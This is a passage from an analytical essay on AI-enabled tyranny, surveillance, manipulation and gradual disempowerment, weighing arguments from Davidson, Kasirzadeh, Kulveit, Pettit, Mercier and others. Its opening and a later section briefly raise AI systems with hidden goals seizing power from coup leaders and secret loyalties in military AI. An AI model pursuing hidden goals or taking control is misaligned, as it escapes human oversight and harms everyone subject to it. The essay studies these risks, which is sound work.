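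Copying a program perfectly also doesn't guarantee that it will keep doing what its author wanted. A dictator might tell it to preserve the nation's traditional way of life. Three hundred years later, it would have to decide what this meant for people living on Mars, and its policy could be quite different even if its code hadn't changed. Davidson and colleagues raise the more immediate problem that the AI systems behind a coup might have hidden goals and later take power from its leaders. Neither failure would necessarily free anybody, because the machines would still control the weapons. Humans could lose control permanently even if the dictator's policy did not survive.

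### Whether rivals would remain

Foreign competition is the other weak point. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that if coup leaders control only one state, other states could prevent lock-in, unless a treaty against interference were itself locked in. The leaders could secure permanent control by dominating the world, which might happen if AI progress became so fast that one country gained an overwhelming lead and someone then seized power there. Surveillance of that country's citizens would contribute little to such a lead, which would come from research, industry and weapons.

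Countries could also give up their independence voluntarily. In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of other disasters could be used to justify a world government that later turned totalitarian. On this view, some proposed safety measures would add to the risk, including the global monitoring that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed as a defence against dangerous technology. Caplan wrote, however, that he had never lost a night's sleep over the thought that campaigns against global warming or asteroids would end in totalitarianism.

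But AI might make rivals less of a threat to a closed country. Caplan's dilemma is that such a country can keep up with freer societies only by exposing its future leaders to them. If AI systems did the country's research and read the foreign journals, those future leaders could stay at home. The country would also need fewer capable people who think for themselves. The chance of tyranny in a single country may therefore be higher than the 0.1% Caplan gave for a tyrannical world government if the number of countries stays the same.

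A longer-lasting dictatorship in one powerful state seems considerably more plausible than a permanent one over the whole world. 80,000 Hours points out that a dictatorship in one large country could still oppress a substantial fraction of humanity indefinitely. That would be one of the worst things ever to happen, although people elsewhere would keep their freedom and some chance of helping.

### A catastrophe without a tyrant

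*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), describes an accumulative hypothesis of how civilisation could end. Under this hypothesis, smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Climate change is comparable, because no single car or power station causes it, but their emissions add up.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040 called the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the story, AI assistants run homes and cities, and their personalised propaganda and fabricated videos have made it almost impossible to agree on basic facts. Mass surveillance has spread through democracies as well as autocracies, so people keep their opinions to themselves. Automation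 has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out. After years of fabricated information, people don't know which instructions to trust, and governments that have lost public confidence cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

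In this story, surveillance and manipulation make people less able to cope with the disaster, but they don't cause the blackout, and most of the immediate destruction comes from failed infrastructure and war. The same society might have stayed unhappy and badly governed for decades without the cyberattack, and it might have repaired the grid and recovered if it hadn't been manipulated and surveilled for years beforehand. Kasirzadeh therefore gives a reason to take these harms more seriously in combination with others, but not to expect them to end civilisation on their own.

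*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes several problems that would each make the others harder to deal with. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state. A series of attacks or accidents could exhaust the people and institutions that respond to them. Rich people could buy protection from many of the harms and lose interest in fixing them, while disinformation could prevent the public from agreeing on what was wrong.

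### Where the threshold would come from

The accumulative hypothesis needs a threshold beyond which society can no longer repair the damage, not just a growing list of harms. A toy calculation shows where such a threshold could come from. If AI adds 4 points of damage a year on a scale from 0 to 100, and society repairs a fifth of the existing damage each year, the damage will level off at 20, because a fifth of 20 is 4. If AI adds 6 points a year, the damage will level off at 30, which is worse but still involves no threshold.

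Now suppose that damage also weakens the ability to make repairs, as Bales describes. At damage level *D*, let the amount that society repairs each year be

0.2 × *D* × (1 − *D*/100).

Society never repairs more than 5 points of damage a year. If AI adds 4 points a year, damage settles at about 28, and society recovers from any shock that doesn't push damage above about 72. Above that level, damage keeps growing. If AI adds 6 points a year, repairs never catch up, even without a shock. In the first version of the model, society could tolerate the same increase from 4 to 6 points.

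Whether the damage becomes permanent therefore depends on how quickly it erodes a society's ability to repair it. Climate scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air, but nobody has measured this rate of erosion for a real society. Kasirzadeh does not estimate where the critical threshold lies and calls for researchers to model these feedbacks and test the models against historical data. Until they do, it is hard to tell a society approaching collapse from one going through a bad decade.

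Bales notes that dramatic AI accidents might lead to careful regulation, which could then reduce other harms, but deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong. That focus is reasonable for showing that a danger deserves attention, but it can't establish how likely the danger is.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is better evidence that a crisis can spread quickly around the world than that it could be unrecoverable, because societies kept functioning and scientists used the same global connections to develop and distribute vaccines.

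### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that requires neither a tyrant nor a sudden collapse. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike, sue and choose what to buy. Institutions also need people to do almost everything, and would stop working if they mistreated too many people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think we overlook this dependence because we have never seen a society without it.

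Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas help to provide a cup of coffee because they want to be paid, and the customer can pay because somebody wants their work in turn. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did the work more cheaply, most of that money would by default go elsewhere, and businesses would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. The state could support people through welfare payments, but those people would then depend on its willingness to keep paying.

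Something similar could happen to government. A state that depends on taxing its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, but it would have less reason to listen to them if most of its money came from taxing AI profits. Davidson and colleagues compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of governments that live on oil or minerals to become less accountable. If AI also replaced soldiers and civil servants, citizens would lose the power to withhold that work as well.

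No one has to intend this outcome. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to a competitor that doesn't. Workers stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes automation more necessary. Companies that grow rich from AI use their money to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws make them richer. Each step may look like progress, since the economy could be growing rapidly. In the milder version, people live comfortably but have little say in where society is going. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs.

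In this argument, cheap labour and competition are enough to start the process, even without mass surveillance or manipulation. Those matter later, when people notice what is happening and try to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which could make it harder for citizens to organise. If the companies that profit from automation also run the assistants through which people learn about it, public resistance might never become strong enough to matter.

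### Would people correct course?

This failure to correct course is the weakest premise in *Gradual Disempowerment*. People can have political power without being useful to the economy. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are reluctant to cut pensions because retired people vote. Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained democratic. Its institutions were already strong when the oil arrived, and some countries might also have strong institutions when AI takes over most work.

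Neither example fully answers the argument. Pensioners live in a country that still needs workers, and many of those workers are their children or expect to retire themselves. Norway still needs its citizens to teach, nurse and serve in the army. A society that needed hardly anyone's cooperation would have no real precedent, so history can't show that voting alone would protect people. The examples do show that people can lose economic importance without immediately losing political power. Voters could still have the means to act for decades.

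Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a loss of human influence becomes existential only if it is permanent and people have no realistic way to restore it. Handing decisions to AI does not prove that the loss is permanent. If a city lets software decide who receives housing benefit but keeps trained staff and the legal right to overrule it, the council can take back the decisions when the software works badly. If the city dismisses the staff, loses the records of how they worked and signs a contract with the only supplier, it may not be able to. The decline in training that Kulveit and colleagues predict would make the second situation more likely.

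Even then, disempowerment would be permanent only if it outlasted every election, strike and financial crisis that might give people another chance. People can retrain, and a later government can cancel a contract, though at great expense. Kulveit and colleagues identify real pressures against reform, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The lack of a plan in early 2025 is a good reason for concern, but it doesn't show that people would fail to find one over several decades.

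The two routes could also combine. Bales suggests that AI might first weaken some states and that authoritarians might then use the disorder to seize power and build much stronger ones. The accumulated harms would then only have to leave civilisation unable to resist a coup, not destroy it, and permanence would again depend on whether the new rulers could control their machines and their rivals.

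### Why concentrated power might be a catastrophe

Some people will accept that AI could concentrate power enormously but deny that this would be an existential catastrophe. Great powers and monopolies have dominated large parts of the world before, and humanity recovered. The people in control might also govern well. A benevolent ruler with excellent AI advice could conceivably reduce poverty and disease faster than many elected governments.

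Bales replies that the closest historical precedents, such as totalitarian states, suggest widespread suffering could easily follow. Even if life were bearable, a world controlled by a few people would be unlikely to flourish as it otherwise might have. If this lasted, it could destroy humanity's long-term potential. Davidson and colleagues add that a ruler who needs nobody's cooperation could act entirely on personal whim, so everything would depend on one person's character.

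Past rulers sometimes governed well because they feared revolt or needed taxes, and a ruler with an automated army would have neither reason to do so. A benevolent ruler could still become cruel with age or choose a worse successor. But Bales says only that concentrated power might be an existential catastrophe *if* it persisted for the long term, so bad rule alone would not be enough. A company that dominated the world for thirty years before a government broke it up would not qualify, however much harm it did.

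The reply also depends on how much people value governing themselves. Suppose an AI-run state kept everyone safe, healthy and prosperous for ten thousand years but never let them change its basic rules. Sienicki and Sienicki would count this as permanent disempowerment. Someone who cares only about welfare might call it a success, but someone who thinks people must be able to correct their own mistakes would see it as a terrible loss, especially if the rules contained a moral error that nobody had recognised when the state began.

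## The case that it already harms self-government

Many civil-liberties campaigners and political philosophers argue that AI surveillance and manipulation are already making people lose control over their own lives and over those who govern them. They consider this a serious harm even if a later generation puts it right. Some of their objections don't depend on evidence that anyone has changed their behaviour. *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity* (2025), a law review article on social media, notes that some critics object to the unequal relationship between platforms and users, whatever effects the platforms have.

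### Power that nobody uses

Philosophers call this kind of relationship domination, which means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, even if that power is never used. The idea goes back to ancient Rome, where writers held that a slave with a kind master was still a slave. It is known as the republican view of freedom, after the Roman republic.

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Philip Pettit (2024) compares this view with two others by treating choices as doors. For the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, people are unfree only if something blocks the door they want to use. Isaiah Berlin objected in the twentieth century that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison. Berlin therefore required every door to be open, including those a person doesn't want to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close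 a door at will, because otherwise people would get through only with the doorkeeper's permission.

Matthew Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) applies Pettit's test for domination to algorithms. Under this test, one party dominates another if it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make.

Suppose that people of perfect integrity run the company behind the assistant in the hospital example. They keep the woman's records but never misuse them or slant an answer, and they never will. She gets honest advice about the closure and goes to the protest undisturbed. By Pettit's test, the company still dominates her, because it could have hidden the protest from her or cut her off from her bank, and no court or regulator could have stopped it.

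Now suppose that the same people run the company in the same way and keep the same records, but auditors can inspect every instruction to the assistant, courts can punish misuse, and she can challenge any decision about her. Her daily life is the same, but the company can no longer interfere in it with impunity. The republican objection is therefore to unchecked power, and collecting data matters mainly because it creates that power.

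The historian Quentin Skinner took a stricter view in an interview with Richard Marshall after the Snowden disclosures, saying that only the absence of surveillance could guarantee freedom. But he accepted that security might require some surveillance. In that case, he said, people must know in advance which activities the state watches, why, and what penalties they might face, and the watchers must answer to Parliament as well as the government.

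### What a kind operator takes away

Someone who cares only about actual interference will object that the woman has lost nothing if the company is certain never to misuse its power. One answer is that nobody can be certain, because companies change owners. Another is that people who know about such power start to guard what they say. Venkatasubramanian, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, mentions disconnecting the family's Amazon speaker for fear that someone might later misconstrue their political discussions.

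Both answers work for real companies but not for this example, in which the company never changes and the woman suspects nothing. That leaves a claim about her status. Pettit thinks free people should be able to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and the company's power gives her such a reason whether she knows it or not. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) say it would be wrong to cut off some of a sleeping person's hair to benefit somebody else, even if the person never noticed. They think people have a similar authority over who may observe them. Readers who don't share this intuition can still accept the argument about real companies, because no real company can guarantee that it will always be kind.

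A more practical objection is that users can leave. IAI's *The Big Brotherhood of Digital Giants Is Taking Away Our Freedom* compares them to Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband indulges her but has legal power over her. If she could divorce him only to live under another husband with the same power, she would still not be free. Hamilton adds that avoiding Google would mean giving up much of the internet, often including what people need for work, and that those who leave still live under politicians chosen by those who stay. According to Benn and Lazar, being careful with personal data may not help much either, because a model trained on a fifth of a population can guess sensitive facts about the rest from the few details they can't avoid sharing.

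### Where the domination argument is weaker

Newspapers and television stations can also influence people without asking them. Hamilton accepts this and says that republicans could criticise them too. But if every large newspaper dominates its readers, the concept of domination is too broad to settle which cases need new laws. An AI assistant differs in at least one relevant way, because nobody else sees what it tells a user. A newspaper prints the same article for everyone, so its rivals can read it and reply.

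Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that software could reduce domination because it has no will of its own and doesn't decide according to mood. But they think it can do so only if citizens can contest the decisions and have equal influence over the people who control the software. Otherwise a bank could dominate its customers through a loan algorithm as easily as through a loan officer. Hamilton agrees and considers their argument complementary to his own.

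This condition assumes that somebody controls the software. If officials have gradually handed so many decisions to software that no human is effectively in charge, it is unclear who dominates the public. Pettit holds that only agents can dominate people, though impersonal arrangements can make it easier for them. The argument therefore fits states and companies better than it fits rule by algorithms that nobody controls, unless the AI systems themselves count as agents.

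Thomas Simpson argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that citizens need enough collective power to resist their government, but that a group that powerful could also dominate any individual. Voters who can order an operator to stop watching them could order it to watch an unpopular minority instead. If Simpson is right, no institution can abolish domination, though auditors, courts and rights of appeal could still reduce it a great deal.

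### Being steered to the right answer

The autonomy argument is about power that someone actually uses. Suppose a city votes on a flood barrier that is worth building. An AI assistant shows parents exaggerated pictures of flooded streets and gives thrifty residents a false figure for their insurance bills. The barrier wins, and the city is safer. But whoever instructed the assistant made the decision that the residents carried out with their votes.

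In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, Thomas Christiano calls it wrongful manipulation to knowingly exploit a flaw in another person's reasoning to get them to think or do something they otherwise wouldn't. He argues that this is bad for democracy for three reasons: it prevents people from reaching conclusions they could justify to themselves, it replaces their aims with someone else's, and it can keep them from understanding other people's interests. In the flood example, a farmer upstream might lose a field to the barrier, and residents who voted out of panic never had to consider whether that was fair.

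*Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (2025) connects this to the legitimacy of elections, which depends on voters making free and informed decisions. A good result doesn't restore that legitimacy. If it did, a dictator with excellent judgement would have as good a claim to rule as an elected government.

Christiano allows some steering. An employer who enrols workers in a pension unless they opt out exploits their inertia, but this is usually not wrongful because most of them would choose the pension if they had time to think. An operator's similar defence of the barrier would be weaker, because workers can find out the facts and opt out, while the residents would have to discover that they had been deceived. Anyone who manipulates voters can claim that the voters would have agreed eventually, and the only reliable way to check is to let them deliberate.

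Benn and Lazar are more sceptical about the harm to individuals. Much online advertising just shows people products they are likely to want, and it has only weak effects on any one person. They see the serious harm in the combined effect on many people. Suppose an operator switches one vote in 200 from one candidate to the other in a two-candidate election with ten million voters. That is 50,000 votes, which changes the margin by 100,000 votes, or one percentage point. A typical voter has a 99.5% chance of being unaffected, yet the operator could have chosen the winner of an election decided by half a point.

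Experiments are needed to test whether AI can move that many votes. The autonomy argument depends on the answer in a way that the domination argument doesn't, because a manipulative message doesn't reduce the autonomy of someone who ignores it. Christiano worries mainly that the effects would be unequal. People with time, money and well-informed friends could see through the messages, while people without these advantages would be steered by others whose interests conflict with their own.

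### Laws that nobody can break

Surveillance could also damage self-government by making it harder for a society to change its mind. A 2026 essay on Schneier's website, *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, imagines AI systems that enforce any rule a government chooses the way speed cameras enforce speed limits, detecting every minor offence and fining the offender immediately. It argues that this would eliminate the countercultures in which people try out new ways of living before the majority accepts them. Its examples are same-sex relationships and cannabis, which were once illegal and considered immoral, then came to be considered moral while still illegal, and were finally legalised.

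In 1960 every American state had a law against sodomy. Gay people still met in bars and private homes, because the police could raid some of these places but not watch all of them. People who met there formed friendships, couples and campaigning organisations. As more of them lived openly, other Americans discovered that they had gay relatives and colleagues, and found it harder to believe that gay people were wicked. Illinois was the first state to repeal its law, and the Supreme Court struck down the remaining laws in 2003.

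Under the system the essay describes, cameras would have identified everyone who entered a gay bar, phone records would have shown who went home together, and fines would have arrived the next morning. The bar would probably have closed within weeks, and few people would have dared to start an organisation or tell their families. Campaigners could still have argued for tolerance in the abstract, but without the example of thousands of ordinary couples living harmlessly outside the law.

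However, strict enforcement can speed up reform. The 2003 ruling began with an arrest in Houston, where police responding to a false report of a gunman charged two men with having sex. Texas rarely enforced its law, which made it easier for most people to ignore. If police had fined every American who smoked cannabis in the 1970s, millions of voters would have had a reason to demand legalisation. Total enforcement is therefore most dangerous to small, unpopular groups, because the majority can tolerate their punishment indefinitely.

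The essay goes too far in saying that social progress would become impossible to the extent that surveillance chills such experiments. Some moral change requires no rule-breaking. For example, nobody had to commit a crime to show that a country could manage without the death penalty. Weak enforcement also protects violent husbands and employers who steal wages. The argument is strongest against perfect enforcement of rules about private life, where people who break a rule may be the best evidence that it is wrong.

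It is also partly a forecast, because no democracy enforces its laws this completely. The essay does give an example from China, where cameras in Beijing recognised a man who had failed to repay loans, and a billboard displayed his face, name and identity number. Separate evidence is needed to show how much surveillance makes people hold back in practice.

### Zuboff and surveillance capitalism

Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) explains why companies would build such systems even if no government asked them to. A search engine needs the words of a query to answer it, but it can also record what the user clicks on, where they are and how long they hesitate. In Kenneth Lipartito's summary (*Surveillance Capitalism*, 2021), Zuboff calls the data that a company doesn't need for its service "behavioural surplus", and the company uses it to make predictions about people,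 which it can sell to advertisers.

In Zuboff's account, companies move from predicting behaviour to shaping it because predictions are worth more if they come true. She calls this "instrumentarian" power, which a Cato Institute review describes as knowing and shaping people's behaviour to serve someone else's ends. It differs from totalitarian power because the company doesn't care what people believe, as long as they click, buy or go where its customers want.

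Zuboff's critics say that she takes companies' claims about this power at face value. An advertising company has a reason to tell its customers that it can control what people do. Writing in 2021, before chatbots were common, Benn and Lazar say that Zuboff's description of people as under "remote control" may be hyperbolic, and cite research suggesting that targeted advertising isn't especially effective on individuals. They also point out that outsiders can't measure the companies' influence properly because the companies control the data. Zuboff's claims are therefore hard to confirm or dismiss.

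The New Atlantis argues that Zuboff largely ignores the benefits technology companies have brought. Evgeny Morozov says she can't show that surveillance capitalism is worse than the alternatives because she never explains how the digital economy as a whole produces value.

A dispute over a workplace wellness app shows that companies and employers don't need subtle manipulation to control people. According to The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism*, teachers in West Virginia faced a $25 monthly fee and higher insurance deductibles if they failed to earn 3,000 points in a year under the Go365 scheme. This pressure was financial and didn't depend on accurate predictions about any teacher. The teachers knew what the app was for, and their anger about it helped start a strike, although the scheme had become voluntary by then.

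The criticism of Zuboff therefore leaves much of the domination argument intact, since a company can hide a post, raise a price or close an account whether or not it can change anyone's mind. But the criticism weakens Hamilton's claim that algorithms dominate people's beliefs. Hamilton concedes that recent research has eased some fears about radicalisation, and replies that the potential to influence people is enough for domination. If experiments showed that a company could not change its users' beliefs, however, it would not have that potential.

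Companies have also made political decisions directly. Benn and Lazar note that when governments wanted location data during the COVID-19 pandemic, executives at Apple and Google decided how to balance privacy against public health. Hamilton writes that OpenAI blocked a man who had used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor. Both decisions may have been sensible, but voters had no say in who made them.

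### Authoritarian practices in democracies

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, look for similar problems in government. They compare six AI systems from democracies and autocracies at ten stages, from the original idea to current use. They count a practice as authoritarian if it expands the state's capacity for coercion, weakens accountability, keeps safeguards in name only, controls information, punishes people in advance, or excludes particular groups.

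| System | Place and purpose | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States, tracking number plates | Officers often give vague reasons for searches, so audits reveal little |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, finding suspects | Police have wide discretion over what counts as proportionate use |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, detecting welfare fraud | Tests wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
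| Lavender | Gaza, recommending targets to Israel's military | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target |
| IJOP | Xinjiang, policing | Officials combine medical, location and message data on Uyghurs |
| Sfera | Moscow, paying metro fares by face | Police had used it to detain 141 people over protests by 2022 |

Sania and colleagues found the features that enable these practices in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected these features to vary by type of government. Centralised systems such as Sfera escape oversight because the executive controls them. Flock's network escapes it because police, businesses and residents' associations in thousands of cities share the cameras and data, so no single body is responsible for misuse or able to shut the network down. These practices don't require powerful AI. In Xinjiang, advanced cameras collected the data, but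 simple rules determined whom the police detained.

The comparison shows that authoritarian practices can occur in a democracy, but six systems are too few to show how common they are or whether they add up to authoritarian rule. Sania and colleagues also left the study of features that might limit abuse to later research. Amsterdam had such limits, and city officials dismantled SlimmeCheck after audits found bias. Lavender fits poorly in an argument about self-government because the people it identified in Gaza were not citizens of the state using it.

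### Whether to call it a catastrophe

Sania and colleagues want governments to treat AI-enabled authoritarianism as a current risk instead of one that depends on future AI models. People who take this view may see talk of permanent tyranny as a distraction. A family in Amsterdam wrongly accused of welfare fraud needs an appeal this month, and debating the distant future won't get them one. The debate may even make their case seem trivial because it doesn't threaten anyone's long-term future.

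People can also use catastrophic language to justify more surveillance. If a disaster would be bad enough, the harm from almost any measure that might prevent it seems small by comparison. Caplan's warning about world government applies here, because a state could cite the danger of an AI-enabled coup as a reason to monitor everyone who uses powerful AI, and so build much of the system that its citizens feared.

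The reply is that describing an extreme outcome can help prevent the lesser one. The essay on Schneier's website describes a frightening future to argue for choices people can make now, such as banning facial recognition, limiting how long companies and governments keep data, and breaking up powerful alliances between them. Once a city deletes a database, no one can use it against a protester next week or to help a dictator in twenty years.

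This works when the same measure prevents both harms, but some measures prevent only one. Checking military AI for secret loyalties would do nothing for the family in Amsterdam, and a better appeals process for welfare claimants would do little to stop a coup. Governments with limited time and money would have to choose between such measures.

Venkatasubramanian compares AI to nuclear energy, which people could use safely only under restrictive controls. The comparison supports acting before the worst happens. But governments adopted many of the nuclear controls after Hiroshima and Nagasaki were destroyed, so the history is better evidence that people act after a catastrophe than that they act on warnings of one.

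## The case that the danger is overstated

People also act on warnings that turn out to be wrong. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary announced that flashing "Eat popcorn" on a cinema screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, had greatly increased popcorn sales. Britain later banned the technique on television, although Vicary had by then admitted that the experiment was a gimmick. Sceptics suspect fears of AI manipulation will look similar in hindsight. Some think the harm is small, some think it is serious but temporary, and some think it is nothing new.

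### People are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are not naturally gullible. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. Mercier thinks people therefore evolved to check what others tell them. They compare a claim with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is in a position to know and what the speaker might gain by misleading them. Mercier argues that most mass persuasion fails these checks, and cites research on Nazi radio propaganda, which increased antisemitism where it was already common but backfired where it was not.

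Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, apply this view to AI that generates text and images. They argue that demand rather than supply limits how much misinformation people consume. The internet already contains far more false stories than anyone reads, most of them free. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, does most of the reading. A program that writes a million more stories changes little, because people who want them can already find them and nobody has more time to read.

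AI also helps reliable journalists. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite an estimate that AI would have to boost the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to gain as much readership. Suppose people read 50 reliable stories for every false one. If AI makes reliable stories 1% more popular, people read an extra half a reliable story, and false stories would have to become 50% more popular to gain as much.

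The 2024 elections support the sceptics. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) conclude that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more than AI. This is reassuring about fake videos and mass-produced false articles, but less informative about AI assistants, which had far fewer users then.

The argument is also weaker for an assistant than for a propagandist. Someone who has received good advice from an assistant about tax and recipes for a year has sensible grounds for trusting it, so it would pass Mercier's checks. Demand doesn't protect the woman who asks about her local hospital either, because she wants information about the closure and the slant comes with the answer. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier could reply that language models held no direct information about their users. They set aside as entirely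 speculative the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with people at scale and then mislead them. Many assistants now remember past conversations, so that possibility deserves an answer, even though nobody has shown that an operator is exploiting it.

Warning people about AI-generated misinformation may not be enough to protect them. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* describes two experiments with 1,223 participants in total. A misleading AI-written article affected readers' reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. Warning readers beforehand made them trust AI-generated information less in general, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the article afterwards reduced its influence, and combining the warning with the correction eliminated it. The experiments provide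 little evidence about deeply held political beliefs. They suggest that corrections work better than warnings, but other people cannot correct an AI's answer if only one user has seen it.

The arguments from vigilance and demand therefore give strong reason to think that the danger from strangers' lies is overstated. Simon, Altay and Mercier also question how new the problem is, placing current fears in a long line of moral panics about new media. These arguments don't apply to surveillance, because it doesn't depend on persuading anyone.

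### Rivals may cancel each other out

Even if AI can sway people, different systems may sway them in opposite directions. Suppose two parties each have half the vote, and each uses AI to win over 2% of the other's voters. The result stays the same. If only one party can reach voters, it gains one percentage point and its rival loses one, so it leads by two.

Sceptics expect a balance among many AI models to be normal. According to The Indian Express' *India will be leader in AI diffusion at scale* (2026), Nandan Nilekani, chairman of the technology company Infosys, said in October that there would be thousands of AI models and that nobody could own or control the technology. He compared it to electricity, which no single company supplies to the whole world. But a single company often supplies a whole city, and its customers can't easily switch to another grid. The risk of manipulation depends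 on how many independent sources each person uses, not how many exist.

Competition between companies also doesn't guarantee competition between political messages. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, describes a Chinese rule, in force since March 2022, that requires major platforms to file details of any recommendation system that could affect public opinion or mobilise people. Chinese platforms compete hard for users, but a regulator with power over all of them can stop them all from attracting users by hosting the opposition. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, and that AI might do more damage elsewhere.

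In democracies, competing AI systems may fail to offset each other's influence because they are too similar. *Sociopolitical Risks of AI* warns that journalists, policymakers and citizens who all use the same AI systems may converge on the same default views. It adds that political dirty tricks have become almost free to produce, while finding out what happened and correcting the record is still slow and expensive. Rival companies can also share an interest. If the few companies that control the leading models all opposed a tax on AI, a user who checked one assistant against another would find the same slant in both.

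Real competition, where it survives, makes a lasting, one-sided shift in opinion much less likely, but it doesn't protect privacy. If ten competing companies each keep a file on the same woman, the state can ask any of the ten for theirs. The autonomy argument also still applies, because voters are deceived even when two campaigns deceive equal numbers of them.

### Rulers may be misled by their own tools

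A ruler who controls every channel of communication may have trouble finding out what people think. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that governments need feedback to notice their mistakes. Democracies get it from votes, protests and the press. Autocrats suppress these sources, and machine learning seems to offer a safe replacement because it can estimate what people want without letting them vote. But frightened people give false signals, so a system trained on those signals confirms the ruler's errors.

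This could become a loop. Suppose a ruler starts closing village schools and uses software to estimate discontent from public posts.

| Year | Residents who oppose the closures | Opponents who say so online | Discontent the software reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| 2 | 35% | 25% | 9% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% | 4% |

After the first year, police visit some of the critics, and others notice and go quiet. Reported discontent falls. The ruler concludes that people have accepted the school closures and closes more schools, which makes more people angry, while the police keep visiting the few who still complain. By the third year, reported discontent has fallen by almost three-quarters, but real opposition has grown by a third. The ruler could correct the estimate if he knew how many opponents were keeping quiet, but he can't count them because they are afraid to reveal their views.

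Officials can distort the data further. Farrell and colleagues describe China's campaign against rural poverty, in which some officials moved people from their villages into city apartments to improve the statistics, only for them to fall back into poverty. Xi Jinping had presented the campaign as a triumph of big data and AI, but later worried about relying on uniform numerical targets.

Fear can also make the software less accurate. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the political scientist Eddie Yang, who tested this with Chinese censorship data. AI became less accurate at censoring as existing censorship and repression increased, and the loss was greater during crises, when a government most needs accuracy. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), this happens because people who expect punishment censor themselves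 or write in puns and coded language, which leaves the software fewer clear examples of dissent to learn from. Chinese internet users, for example, wrote about "river crabs" because the term sounds like the Chinese word for "harmony", an official euphemism for censorship.

This weakness has a partial remedy. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), adding more censored data barely improved Yang's model, but Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people spoke more freely, improved it significantly. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, also warn that data from democracies can help AI that autocracies use for repression. Large language models have presumably learned from much of this uncensored material, so a shortage of local examples should matter less to a censor now than it did to Yang's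 model.

### Would private messages or behaviour escape the loop?

A ruler could also use software to read private messages. People complain more freely to a sister than in public, so the software's estimate would be closer to the real 40%. But this works only while people believe their messages are private. Once the police arrest someone over a message, other people become more careful about what they write, so a ruler who openly punishes people for private messages can't rely on those messages to measure opinion for long.

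Wartime codebreakers face the same problem, and they protect their source by acting on only some of what they learn. An autocrat could do this by changing what people see in their feeds instead of arresting them. People who don't know they are being watched have no reason to hide their opinions, so the loop is weakest for the quiet steering that worries critics of AI assistants. But the ruler and every local police chief with access to the data would have to hold back from arrests that would reveal the surveillance.

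Behavioural data is better for finding out who meets whom than for learning which policy has made people angry. Behaviour is harder to fake than speech, because a man can praise the government online every day but can't easily avoid travelling, spending money or meeting friends. If he moves his savings abroad and takes his children out of the state youth club, software may infer that he is unhappy, but it can't tell why. He may hate the government or be planning to join his brother in Canada. Opponents can also avoid some tracking by leaving their phones at home.

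*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that a state would still make errors whatever data it collected, because real threats are rare, citizens adapt and officials manipulate the figures. A regime can only choose between missing more opponents and accusing more loyal citizens, which the essay calls the autocrat's calibration dilemma. But a government that mainly wants to frighten people can tolerate many false accusations.

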